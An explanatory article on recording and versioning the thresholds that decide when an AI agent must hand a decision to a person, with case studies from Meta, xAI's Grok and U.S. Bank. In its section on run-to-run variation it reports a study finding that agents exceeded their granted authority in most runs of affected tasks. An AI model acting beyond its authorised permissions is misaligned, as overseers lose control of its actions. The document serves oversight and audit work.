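# Version control of AI escalation thresholds and the record of what a deployed system was authorised to do

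## What an escalation threshold is and what a record of it must show

An escalation threshold is a limit beyond which an AI system must pass the decision to a person. The limit can be an amount of money, a score, or a condition written in words. Retailers, lenders and content platforms set these limits so that software can make routine decisions while staff review the costly or doubtful ones.

An escalation threshold is a setting, and people change settings after a system goes live. Version control, a practice from software engineering, means keeping every past value of a setting, along with when each change was made, who made it and why. A customer, an auditor or a court may ask months later what the system could do by itself on a particular day and who had agreed to it, and an organisation needs this history to answer because the current value may be different.

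### The main forms

The simplest escalation threshold is a money limit. LiveKit, a company that sells software for voice agents, gives the example of a $50 billing question, which the agent can settle, and a $5,000 refund request, which should involve a human. Ordinary code, not the language model, compares the amount with the limit.

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that is meant to be the probability that the system's answer is correct. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe the usual arrangement: the system acts on answers that score above the threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. As for where the threshold should sit, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it from two costs. Let $c_\ell$ be the cost of a human review and $c_w$ the larger cost of acting on a wrong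 answer. Acting on an answer that has probability $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, so the system should escalate when that exceeds the cost of a review:

$$(1-p)\,c_w > c_\ell \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

The threshold is 0.75 if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, and 0.90 if it costs ten times as much. This assumes the score is calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers scored 0.90 are correct. It also helps if the score can take many values. When Alves and Vermeersch had a small language model state its own confidence, the scores took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. With a score that coarse, someone could move the threshold a fair distance with no effect, then move it slightly further and release a large block of cases at once.

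A risk score measures how much could go wrong. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) presents open-source governance software that adds points for features such as write access and sensitive data, and multiplies the total for dangerous combinations. In its worked example, a loan-review agent scores 77 out of 100, in the "high" group, and the operator reviews it before it handles live applications. The software scores whole agents, but an organisation can score single cases the same way, for example by adding points for a new customer or a recently changed bank account.

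Some organisations list the actions that always need approval instead of using scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit human confirmation before an agent sends an email, deletes a file or makes a purchase. It also combines several forms in one rule: escalate if the estimated probability of success is below a threshold, or the action is on the irreversible list, or the cost exceeds the agent's budget. When conditions are joined by "or", one can hide the effect of another. The defect-inspection system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) sent an image to a person if its confidence was below 0.90, or if the gap between its two likeliest answers was below 0.10. In the test, the confidence rule had already caught all four images that the gap rule picked out. The record should still include the gap rule, because it would start to matter if someone lowered the 0.90 threshold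 far enough.

The last form is a written instruction in the prompt (the text that tells a language model how to do its job), such as "ask a colleague before refunding anything the customer describes as a gift". The model has to apply this rule itself. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, makes a related distinction between deferral, which the calling software imposes after the model has produced its score, and abstention, where the model has learned to answer "I don't know".

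How well a written instruction works depends on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The share of decisions that were correct given those costs rose from 62.0% to 63.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 75.8% for GPT-5-mini, both small models. With more reasoning also switched on, they reached 78.8% and 87.1%, so written rules can help. A record that includes the instruction but not the model therefore omits part of what determined the outcome.

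### The refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer's AI agent starts handling refund requests on 3 March 2025. It pays a refund on its own if the amount is at most £200 and its confidence is at least 0.90. Every other case goes to a person.

The agent pays a £180 refund at confidence 0.94. It sends a £180 refund at 0.86 for review, and also a £240 refund at 0.99, because high confidence does not raise the money limit. It pays a refund of exactly £200 at exactly 0.90 without review. "At most £200" and "under £200" are different permissions, so a record that holds only the number 200 does not show which one the retailer gave.

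### Authorised, deployed and observed

People who ask what the threshold was on a given day may mean different things. The authorised setting is the value that an authorised person approved for that period. The deployed setting is the value the running system applied. The escalation rate is the share of cases that reached a person, which is a measurement rather than a setting.

Suppose an engineer at the retailer had typed £2,000 instead of £200 on the morning of the launch. The authorised limit would still be £200, but the deployed limit would be £2,000. The approval document would be accurate, but anyone who relied on it to determine what the agent could do that afternoon would be wrong. A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues more generally that a policy of granting agents the least access they need does not prove that an agent had only that access at the time of an incident.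 It calls for evidence of the permissions in force when the action occurred.

The escalation rate causes a subtler confusion because it can change a lot while both settings stay the same. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month and escalates 30% of them, so staff review 3,000. The retailer then switches to a new model that tends to produce higher confidence scores. The threshold stays at 0.90, but the escalation rate falls to 12% and staff now review 1,200 cases. If the mix of requests is unchanged, the money limit escalates as many cases as before, so the 1,800 cases no longer reviewed are all ones that would have scored below 0.90 under the old model but don't under the new one.

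The arithmetic is easy to see in what *GLiDE* calls coverage, the share of cases a system handles automatically under a confidence threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases that score } \tau \text{ or higher}}{\text{number of all cases}}$$

The organisation chooses $\tau$. The scores come from the model, so a new model changes the answer even though $\tau$ is the same.

The refund figures are made up, but the effect is well documented. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of language models that write peer reviews, compared the models' confidence scores for their reviews. DeepSeek gave a 4 in at least 99% of cases, while Qwen, under one of the two prompts, gave a 5 in 77%. A rule that accepted only scores of 5 would pass most of those Qwen reviews and almost none of DeepSeek's. Changing the prompt moved nearly 27% of GPT-5's scores from 4 to 3. Retraining can also change a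 model's confidence. In *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026), fine-tuning a fake-review classifier on a new domain sharply reduced the number of cases it was unsure about, leaving 248 uncertain and 952 confident.

A threshold of 0.90 also does not determine the share of cases sent to human review. The inspection system in *RobustDefect-LLM* used the same threshold as the refund agent and sent 237 of its 270 test images (87.78%) to human review.

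Whether the retailer should welcome the drop from 3,000 reviews to 1,200 depends on whether the new model is right more often or just more confident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models' beliefs about their own accuracy with their actual accuracy and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also show that a constant overstatement shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the new model overstates its chance of being right by 0.05, a setting of 0.90 works as 0.85 would with an accurate score. The retailer can't tell from the escalation rate which of these has happened, so somebody has to check a sample of the refunds.

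A falling or steady escalation rate is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone loosened a threshold.

### Configuration, baseline and drift

The vocabulary for keeping such a record is older than AI agents. The International Organization for Standardization published the first edition of ISO 10007, its guidelines for configuration management, in April 1995 (ISO, 1995, catalogue entry). A configuration here means the full set of settings that determines how a system operates. For an AI agent, these settings include more than numeric thresholds. *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, counts system prompts, guardrail settings, tool permissions and decision boundaries as configuration, and warns against treating prompt changes as low-risk.

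A baseline is a reviewed and approved configuration against which people measure later changes. The usual definition comes from *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-128. NIST's glossary defines a *baseline configuration* as a documented set of specifications "formally reviewed and agreed on at a given point in time", which people may change only through change control procedures. A running value is not a baseline until someone has reviewed it, and without a date nobody can tell which decisions it governs. The refund agent's baseline of 3 March 2025 holds the £200 limit and the 0.90 threshold. It should also hold the prompt and the model version, preferably all under a single identifier.

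Johnson and colleagues assume that a system changes constantly, and the NIST control on baselines, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2*, calls for new baselines as systems change. Old baselines remain useful as evidence of what applied before.

ISO (2017), the current edition of the guidelines, also defines configuration status accounting as the formal recording and reporting of configuration information, the status of proposed changes, and the progress of approved changes into the product. Under this definition, approving a change and carrying it out are separate facts, each with its own status. Engineers were tracking this distinction between authorised and deployed settings long before language models existed. The practice also extends beyond software. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Configuration status accounting* lists a near-identical definition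 among its terms for railway safety management.

The record for an AI system consists of two logs, and both are needed. The change log holds each change to a setting, with its time, author, approver and reason. The decision log holds each case the system handled, with its inputs, score and outcome. If the decision log shows that the refund agent paid £180 at a confidence of 0.91, the threshold that day could have been 0.90 or 0.50. The change log would show the approved value, but not whether any case came near it. If someone altered the live system without making an entry, the change log would look complete but be wrong about the deployed setting.

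Configuration drift is the growing difference between a system's deployed settings and its approved baseline. *RIVA* (2026), which studies software agents that detect drift in cloud systems, treats drift as a question of whether the actual system matches its written specification. Drift in an AI system can be hard to spot from outside. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes "authority drift", in which an agent gains power through, for instance, a new tool or reduced approval requirements, while the base model, application code and list of software components appear unchanged.

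Model drift is a change in how a model behaves or performs while the organisation's settings stay the same. It can happen because the incoming cases have changed or because the supplier has updated the model behind the same name. Drift can stop an unchanged threshold from working as intended. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on models that screen AI systems for unsafe behaviour, found that without calibration training, confidence scores were not stable across different kinds of input, so a threshold tuned on development data might not carry over to other data.

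The two kinds of drift need different repairs. For configuration drift, the organisation restores the approved value or approves the new one. For model drift, it has to test the system again and may then choose a new threshold, which it logs like any other change. The retailer's model swap can be either kind. If the retailer chose the new model, this is configuration drift, and Quadri lists swapping the model after approval without a fresh review as a form of drift in the agent's definition. If the supplier switched the model unannounced, this is model drift, because the system's behaviour has changed while the retailer's settings have not.

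### Does the record matter if the behaviour varies anyway?

The same settings can produce different behaviour from one run to the next, so a sceptic could say that this record-keeping misses how language models work. There is good evidence of this variation. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of 149 marking criteria per run, and 15 to 28 criteria flipped from pass to fail or back between consecutive runs. They call one recurring error, reading a company's filing for the wrong period, "a property of the run, not of the configuration". This is a case study of a single agent, but few people who work with such systems would be surprised by the result.

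What an agent is permitted to do is also a poor guide to what it does. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority. Among tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in roughly 83–86% of runs on average, so the agents exceeded their authority fairly consistently on those tasks.

A threshold record shows what a system had permission to do, which does not vary from run to run. It does not predict what the system did. A speed limit doesn't show how fast a particular car was going, but without one nobody can say that the driver was speeding. Similarly, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* could count violations only because it had a boundary to count them against.

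Suppose the refund agent pays out £350 with no human review. If the authorised and deployed limits were both £200, a control failed. If the authorised limit was £200 but the deployed limit was higher, somebody changed the live system without approval. If the authorised limit was above £350, the agent acted within its permission, and any complaint should go to whoever approved that limit. Someone reading only the decision log could not tell which of these happened, because the payment looks the same in each case.

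The variation also affects some thresholds more than others. A money limit enforced by ordinary code gives the same result every time for the same amount. A confidence threshold is also fixed, but the score compared with it may vary. Two identical requests could score 0.89 and 0.91, on either side of the threshold, so that one customer waits for a reviewer while the other gets the money at once. Both outcomes comply with the setting, which is a good reason to record the score of every case.

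The objection is strongest against the written instruction. The record can show the exact words the organisation approved and the words in the prompt that day, but not where the model set the threshold when it applied them. This is presumably why the Infosecurity Magazine piece recommends that a separate policy layer make and record each authorisation decision, instead of leaving it to the model's reasoning.

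## How thresholds change after go-live and why the history is lost

The refund agent's £200 limit is a number on a settings screen, and anyone with the right login can change it in seconds. They often have a decent reason, such as a backlog of reviews or a busy sale weekend. How much history is lost depends on how they make the change, because overwriting a number leaves different traces from rewording a prompt or making a phone call.

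### Edits that overwrite the old value

In the invented example, the retailer's staff fall behind on their reviews in spring 2025. On Friday 9 May the head of customer service tells a team leader by phone that the agent may pay up to £300. On Monday 12 May the team leader opens the admin console, replaces 200 with 300 and saves. The console keeps only the current value of each setting, so the old one is lost. It keeps no record of who made the change or when, and nobody writes an entry in the change log.

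The approval document from the launch still gives the limit as £200, and someone may have kept a backup of the settings. The decision log contains unreviewed refunds of £260 and £290 after 12 May and none above £200 before it, so an analyst could estimate the new limit and when it took effect. The payments don't show who raised the limit or whether anybody agreed to it.

### Temporary changes that nobody reverses

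On Friday 28 November 2025, the start of the retailer's biggest sale, the team leader lowers the agent's confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. The plan is to change it back on Monday 1 December, but Monday is busy and nobody does so.

Even a console that keeps every old value would not help much in this case. It would show a change on 28 November and nothing afterwards, because there was no event to log on 1 December. A permanent change would look the same. The console would not show the intended end date, which existed only in a chat message or in the team leader's head.

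Meta made a temporary change of this kind on a much larger scale. Its classifiers score how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the score, Meta leaves the post alone, queues it for a human reviewer or removes it automatically. Lowering the threshold for automatic removal lets the software remove posts with lower scores without human review.

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered these thresholds as a temporary measure. The main public account is the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), a decision by the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation. Meta told the Board that the measure covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board's summary of the decision lists four affected policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta had still not restored the old thresholds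 on 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack.

The case concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Meta's software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. Meta later decided that the removal was a mistake. The Oversight Board could establish all of this, and also that Meta had made the threshold change to put safety first during a surge of violent posts.

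The decision does not give the old or new threshold, only that Meta had "reportedly" lowered thresholds significantly and that this "may have" made the error worse. To know whether the change caused the removal, one would need the video's score and both thresholds. If the score was above the old threshold, the software would have removed the video anyway. Meta's classifiers rejected the appeal on what the company called "a high confidence level", which hints at that possibility but does not give the score. The Board's expedited procedure also leaves no room for extensive research.

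The press did report numbers. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague, described managers tightening comment filters across part of the Middle East, then again only for the Palestinian territories. Warren (2023), a letter from US Senator Elizabeth Warren to Meta's chief executive, quotes the report's figures. Meta normally hid a comment when its software rated a violation 80% certain. It lowered this threshold to 40% over "a swath of the Middle East", and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the same three values, and adds that a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

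Warren and Ynetnews both rely on the Journal, so these accounts count as one source. The figures also concern hiding comments, whereas the Oversight Board was writing about removing content. The two may overlap, since hate speech and harassment policies also apply to comments, but the Board describes Israel and Gaza, while the Journal describes a wider region and then a narrower one. These accounts therefore don't establish that Meta removed the hospital video at a threshold of 25%.

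The figures also lost detail as people repeated them. *Warren, Sanders Slam Zuckerberg, Meta for Suppression of Palestinian-Related Content*, a March 2024 press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, mentions 80% and 25% but omits the step at 40%. Anyone using it to work out what Meta's software could do in mid-October would probably be wrong about much of the region.

In a letter of 14 December 2023, Warren asked Meta for something close to a change log, covering every such threshold change in the previous five years, with the place, dates, language, reason and level of each, and the number of posts affected. The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024) describes the six-page reply. Meta said that in the nine days after 7 October it had removed or labelled as disturbing over 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic, but it gave no breakdown by language.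 Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote back that the reply contained none of the information they needed to compare Meta's treatment of Arabic or Palestine-related content with its treatment of other content. Meta may well have a complete internal log, but people outside the company cannot tell.

The last date on which the public record shows Meta's thresholds still lowered is 11 December 2023, and none of the Meta documents discussed here says that the company restored them, or when. On its page about the case, *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta said it would post no further updates because the Board had made no recommendations. Meta (2024), a human rights update covering the year to 30 June 2024, mentions other steps the company took after 7 October, such as better routing of Arabic content and more moderation resources for Hebrew, but not the thresholds. In its report for the second half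 of 2024, Meta marked as complete a Board recommendation that it explain how it sets thresholds, but a description of that process need not include any dated values.

### Rewritten prompts

Rewriting a prompt can remove an escalation threshold without changing any number. Suppose the refund agent's prompt included an instruction to ask a colleague before refunding a gift. An employee who wants friendlier replies shortens the prompt and cuts that instruction along with several others. Someone who compares the money limit and the confidence threshold before and after the edit will find no difference.

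If the prompt is stored in a text box, the old wording is lost when the employee saves a change. A code repository keeps every version with its date and author, but it is good evidence only if the live system takes its prompt from there.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had trouble with exactly this in 2025. The changes concerned political content and Grok's manner, not when to involve a person, but a written escalation threshold sits in the same kind of text. xAI's statement on the first incident appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to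 unrelated questions. Even the time is slightly uncertain, because California uses daylight time in May: 3:15 could mean 10:15 or 11:15 UTC.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. According to the part of the statement in IT-Online, whoever made the change circumvented it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company did not explain how this person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. It was not the first such episode either. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February as well, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

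xAI promised extra checks, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The public would be able to review every prompt change. That would have given outsiders a dated history of the wording, which very few AI companies offer.

The history proved incomplete within two months. On 7 July, at about 11 PM Pacific time, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic replies, some with Nazi references. NDTV's *We deeply apologise* reports that the update stayed active for 16 hours and that xAI blamed instructions embedded in the code, not the underlying language model. The software developer Simon Willison searched the history of published prompts for one of those instructions,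 which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct", but it wasn't there.

Willison noted that xAI published its prompts by hand, and he recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The instruction may instead have been in code that xAI never meant to publish. Either way, a reader of the public history would have been wrong about which instructions Grok was running on.

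xAI could date both changes to within minutes, so it presumably had more evidence in its own logs. But its May statement describes what the new instruction did without quoting the old or new wording or naming the person responsible.

### Changed vendor defaults

Many settings have a default value that applies if the customer never chooses one. When the supplier changes a default, the deployed setting changes even though nobody at the customer has done anything. The customer's change log has no entry, and its staff may believe that nothing has changed.

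The old default is usually what gets lost. The customer never set it, so never wrote it down, and the settings screen shows only the current value. The supplier's release notes or an email announcing the change may survive, but they help only if they are dated and give both the old and new values.

Morris (2023), in *Facebook is changing its comment settings*, reports that in October 2023 Meta temporarily changed the default for who could comment on some Facebook users' new public posts because of the war. The change was separate from Meta's classifier thresholds and affected a privacy setting, not an escalation threshold, but it worked the same way. A user who later wanted to know who could comment on their posts that month would have to find Meta's blog post, because they had made no change of their own to look up.

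A setting recommended by a supplier can last as long as a default if nobody reviews it. U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in April 2004. Part of the software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the supplier's recommendation, the bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts per month, regardless of the scores. It kept a fixed number until 2013, even after its compliance staff learned that this was inconsistent with industry standards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company agreed was accurate.

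### Approvals and reasons that nobody wrote down

An oral approval creates no record, so only the changed value and the memories of the people in the conversation remain. In the invented example, the head of customer service may say a year later that she agreed to £300 for May only, while the team leader remembers no end date. The deployed limit after May was £300, but anyone checking whether that was also the authorised limit has to decide which of them to believe. This becomes harder once either of them leaves.

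U.S. Bank is an example of what can happen after several years of this. The bank deliberately limited its automated transaction monitoring. The system was not an AI agent, but the limits determined which transactions a person looked at, so they worked much like escalation thresholds.

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. SearchSpace, one bank's monitoring software, ran rules called queries over the bank's transactions and raised alerts for investigators. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting duty, found in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank had 22 queries and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. Once a query reached its cap, investigators never saw further transactions that met its conditions. FinCEN concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. In 2012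 the bank had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

The bank had good evidence that the caps were too low, because many alerts just below the cut-off proved worth reporting. From 2007 its staff investigated samples of these alerts. An internal memo of December 2009 reported that 17 of 47 had led to a suspicious activity report. The memo gave this as 26%, but the correct figure is 36%. In November 2011 staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in this testing over the past year had led to a report. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes a message from the same month that gives a range of 30% to 80% across the four queries tested.

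Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more cases. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead.

The bank kept uneven records of these decisions. It kept no minutes of the meetings that set the monthly quota for unusual transactions, although project memoranda recorded the quota's fall from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, usually with a reason. It did keep minutes for the query caps, but they did not explain the caps. Staff chose which wire-transfer alerts to investigate through a "triage" process that had no written procedure until a regulator asked about it in April 2014. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for wire activity, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank investigated fewer than 100.

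The end of the testing was recorded in the minutes, but with a false reason. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers found below the cut-off would eventually move above it and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. The employee who prepared the minutes knew that the regulator could ask for them, and he deliberately left out the main reason, which was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity the bank lacked the staff to deal with. A change log with a compulsory field for the reason would not have stopped him, since he would have entered the same false reason there.

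New officials arrived in 2012 to run the programme. Their predecessors, including the chief compliance officer, discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, and told them that regulators knew all about how the bank ran its monitoring and had at least tacitly approved it. There was a little truth in this, because in 2008 and 2010 the bank had given its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), documents that contained some alert targets and test results. But it had not disclosed that staffing levels determined the caps, even when the regulator asked how it managed alerts. The new officials had only their predecessors' word that regulators had approved, and no letter from the OCC that they could easily have checked.

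The chief compliance officer also discouraged people from creating records. In December 2012 the new head of anti-money-laundering compliance emailed him about a separate gap, in the monitoring of money transfers. FinCEN found that he dismissed the concerns and told his colleague off for putting them in an email.

The next change came in February 2013, when the bank removed the monthly quota for unusual transactions, as its new compliance head had ordered. The bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about the same 500 alerts a month, and monthly totals then ranged from 380 to 610. A change log entry reading "Quota removed" would have been accurate, but it would have misled even a careful reader, because almost as few transactions reached an investigator as before. The caps on the queries stayed until 2014.

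The bank later re-examined old transactions in a "look-back". The alerts it had suppressed led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. With other failures included, such as unmonitored money transfers by non-customers, the total was 2,121 reports on about $719 million. The look-back focused largely on six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, but FinCEN says the alert limits were in place from at least 2009, so nobody knows how much the bank missed in most of those years.

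In February 2018 FinCEN, in coordination with other agencies, assessed a $185 million penalty against the bank. It later assessed a $450,000 penalty against Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, according to a FinCEN press release.

Investigators could reconstruct this history largely because people had written emails and memos at the time. In 2013 the chief compliance officer removed the references to alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive, but the earlier draft survived. An organisation shouldn't rely on such records surviving by luck, and a retailer that agrees its refund limits by phone will have no emails to consult.

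### Users who stop checking

A threshold can also lose its effect without anyone in charge deciding to change it. If a system needs a person's approval before it acts and the person always approves, the threshold is still there but does very little.

The best public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can switch to automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

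Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. So the previous finding doesn't show that they are careless. The company thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This seems to me a plausible description of how anyone learns to supervise a colleague.

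The figures also come from a single product, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

The effect on the record depends on how the user stops checking. A user who switches on automatic approval changes a setting, but often on their own machine and for one session, where the organisation's change log won't record it. The organisation may have authorised an agent that asks for approval before acting, while half its staff run it without that check.

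A user who keeps the prompts on but clicks "approve" without reading them leaves an even more misleading record. The setting hasn't changed, and the decision log shows a person approving every action, whether they considered it or clicked by reflex. Timestamps may help tell the two apart. If a reviewer at the retailer approves 60 refunds in two minutes, she can't have read them.

### Why each step looked reasonable

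Most of the people in these cases were not trying to hide anything. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how sensible people drift away from a standard. It studies the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a booster rocket.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals, though the design did not allow for any damage. When they first found damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The flights returned safely, and the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next case, so somewhat worse damage looked like a small step. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures, not knowingly breaking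 them.

The refund agent's limit could move in the same way. After the limit has been £300 for a few quiet months, a manager might want to raise it to £350 and see this as an increase of £50. But £350 is £150, or 75%, more than the £200 the retailer approved at launch. The manager can only make that comparison if somebody kept a record of the original limit. Losing the history therefore makes further drift easier, because everyone measures from the current value.

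Meta's change fits this pattern fairly well. Meta lowered its thresholds in October 2023 in response to a real surge of violent posts, and the Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures. But the Board noted that the situation in Gaza when the user posted the hospital video, in the second week of November, did not pose the same challenges as the October attacks. The lower thresholds were still in place even though the original reason for them had weakened.

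U.S. Bank fits Vaughan's account only in part. Cutting the monthly quota made some sense at first, because the queries were better at finding suspicious activity and investigators' time was limited. By 2012, though, the officials in charge had years of test results showing what they were missing, and they chose to stop the tests. Vaughan's engineers believed the risk was acceptable, whereas the bank's former head of anti-money-laundering compliance described the programme in 2013 as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the regulator.

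Her account applies better to the officials who joined the bank in 2012. They inherited caps that had been in place for years and were assured that the regulator knew about them. Even so, one of them ordered an end to the monthly quota, but the caps on the queries stayed in place for more than a year after his order. In 2014 he told the bank's new chief risk officer that the OCC had not known about the practice.

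## Establishing the baseline: finding every setting that decides when a person is asked

Nobody can log a change to a setting they don't know about, so a useful baseline has to include every setting that can decide whether a person sees a case. If asked what the refund agent may do alone, the retailer's staff would probably name the £200 limit and the 0.90 confidence threshold, but there are several others.

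### Following one case from request to payment

The best way to find these settings is to follow a real case through the system, from the customer's message to the payment, and at each step write down anything that could stop the case, send it to a person or let it through. Design documents are quicker to read, but they describe what the builders intended, and the live system may have changed since.

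Suppose, in the invented example, that a customer asks for a £180 refund on a coat and mentions that it was a gift. The agent's confidence is 0.94. Both numeric thresholds allow the payment, but the prompt includes an instruction to ask a colleague about gifts, so the case should go to a person. Someone who had listed only the thresholds would expect the agent to pay.

The table lists the places to check, with invented entries for the refund agent.

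| Place | What to look for | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Business application | Rules that act before the agent sees a case or after it decides | Accounts under fraud review go straight to staff |
| Prompt | Written instructions to ask, refuse or go ahead | "Ask a colleague before refunding anything the customer describes as a gift" |
| Agent framework (the software that connects the model to its tools) | Approval switches for each tool, limits on retries | After three failed attempts, the case goes to a person |
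| Policy engine (a separate program that checks proposed actions against rules) | The exact comparison | Pay if the amount is at most the limit and the confidence is at least the threshold |
| Tool permissions | What the agent's account can do | It can issue refunds but cannot change bank details |
| Vendor console | Values that staff can edit, and defaults they have never touched | Limit £200, threshold 0.90 |

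Following one case won't reveal every setting, because a case that stops at the first check never reaches the later ones. The retailer should follow at least one refund that the agent pays, and one for each known reason to escalate. It should also find out what happens when something breaks. For example, if the model returns no confidence score, some code treats the missing score as zero and escalates, while other code skips the check and pays the refund. The programmer may not have realised that this choice determines when a person is asked.

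Each entry in the inventory should record the setting's value, unit, location and who can change it. Staff should read the value from the live system and include the defaults. They can check the refund limit by testing refunds of £200.00 and £200.01 in a copy of the system with the same settings.

### Which setting prevails

Two settings often apply to the same case and disagree, so the inventory has to record which one wins. In many systems the strictest does, because an action must pass every check. If a refund has to pass several money limits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and several confidence thresholds $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$, the values that matter are

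$$\ell_{\text{effective}} = \min(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n), \qquad \tau_{\text{effective}} = \max(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m)$$

Quadri describes the governance software KYA as having three layers of checks, on the user's role, the proposed action and the particular tool. An agent may do only what all three layers allow.

A record of one setting can overstate what the agent could do. If the retailer's payment tool had had its own cap of £250, the team leader's change to £300 on 12 May 2025 would have raised the effective limit only to £250.

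In many other systems, the most specific setting wins, so a £500 limit for loyal customers would override a general limit of £200. Even security products differ. Quadri notes that Google Cloud's deny policies can narrow a permission but never broaden it, whereas supplementary policies in Windows App Control can only add to what the system allows.

An organisation's settings can also depend on defaults that someone else controls. By default, KYA requires explicit approval for any agent with a risk score of 85 or more. An organisation that uses the software can lower that cut-off, so that more agents need approval, but it can't raise it. Administrators of the whole platform, however, can loosen the defaults. An organisation relying on a default would then have a looser setting without having changed anything, so its baseline should record the platform's value as well as its own.

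Conflicts between a prompt and ordinary code are harder to describe. If the prompt lets the refund agent pay up to £500 but the code stops it at £200, the £200 limit always applies. If the prompt tells the agent to ask about anything over £100, the model will usually do so. But it may sometimes fail to ask, and the code will then let a £150 refund through. An accurate entry for this agent would list a firm limit of £200 and an instruction to ask above £100, which the model usually follows.

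Staff can settle most of these questions by running a test case that the two settings treat differently. They should write the result next to both settings, since the next person to change one may not know about the other.

### Writing the inventory down

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts in a product, and software companies publish similar lists of the components in their programs. *AgentRiskBOM* extends the idea to what an agent is authorised to do. Its format has fields for the agent's tools and their permissions, its level of autonomy, the actions that need approval, the credentials it holds and the logs it keeps. Each document has a version and can carry a timestamp and a signature. Reviewers can compare two versions before a release, and investigators can use an old version to check whether an agent was authorised to take a harmful action.

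The format also lets people mark a field as unknown. This is better than leaving it out, because a reviewer who sees that an approval rule is unknown can ask about it.

The researchers wrote documents for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and all of them fitted the format. They then applied up to three random changes to each document, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. A comparison program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

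This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program compared two structured documents and it would be surprising if it had missed a changed field. The experiment didn't test the hard part, which is making sure that somebody updates the document when the live agent changes. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on accurate declarations.

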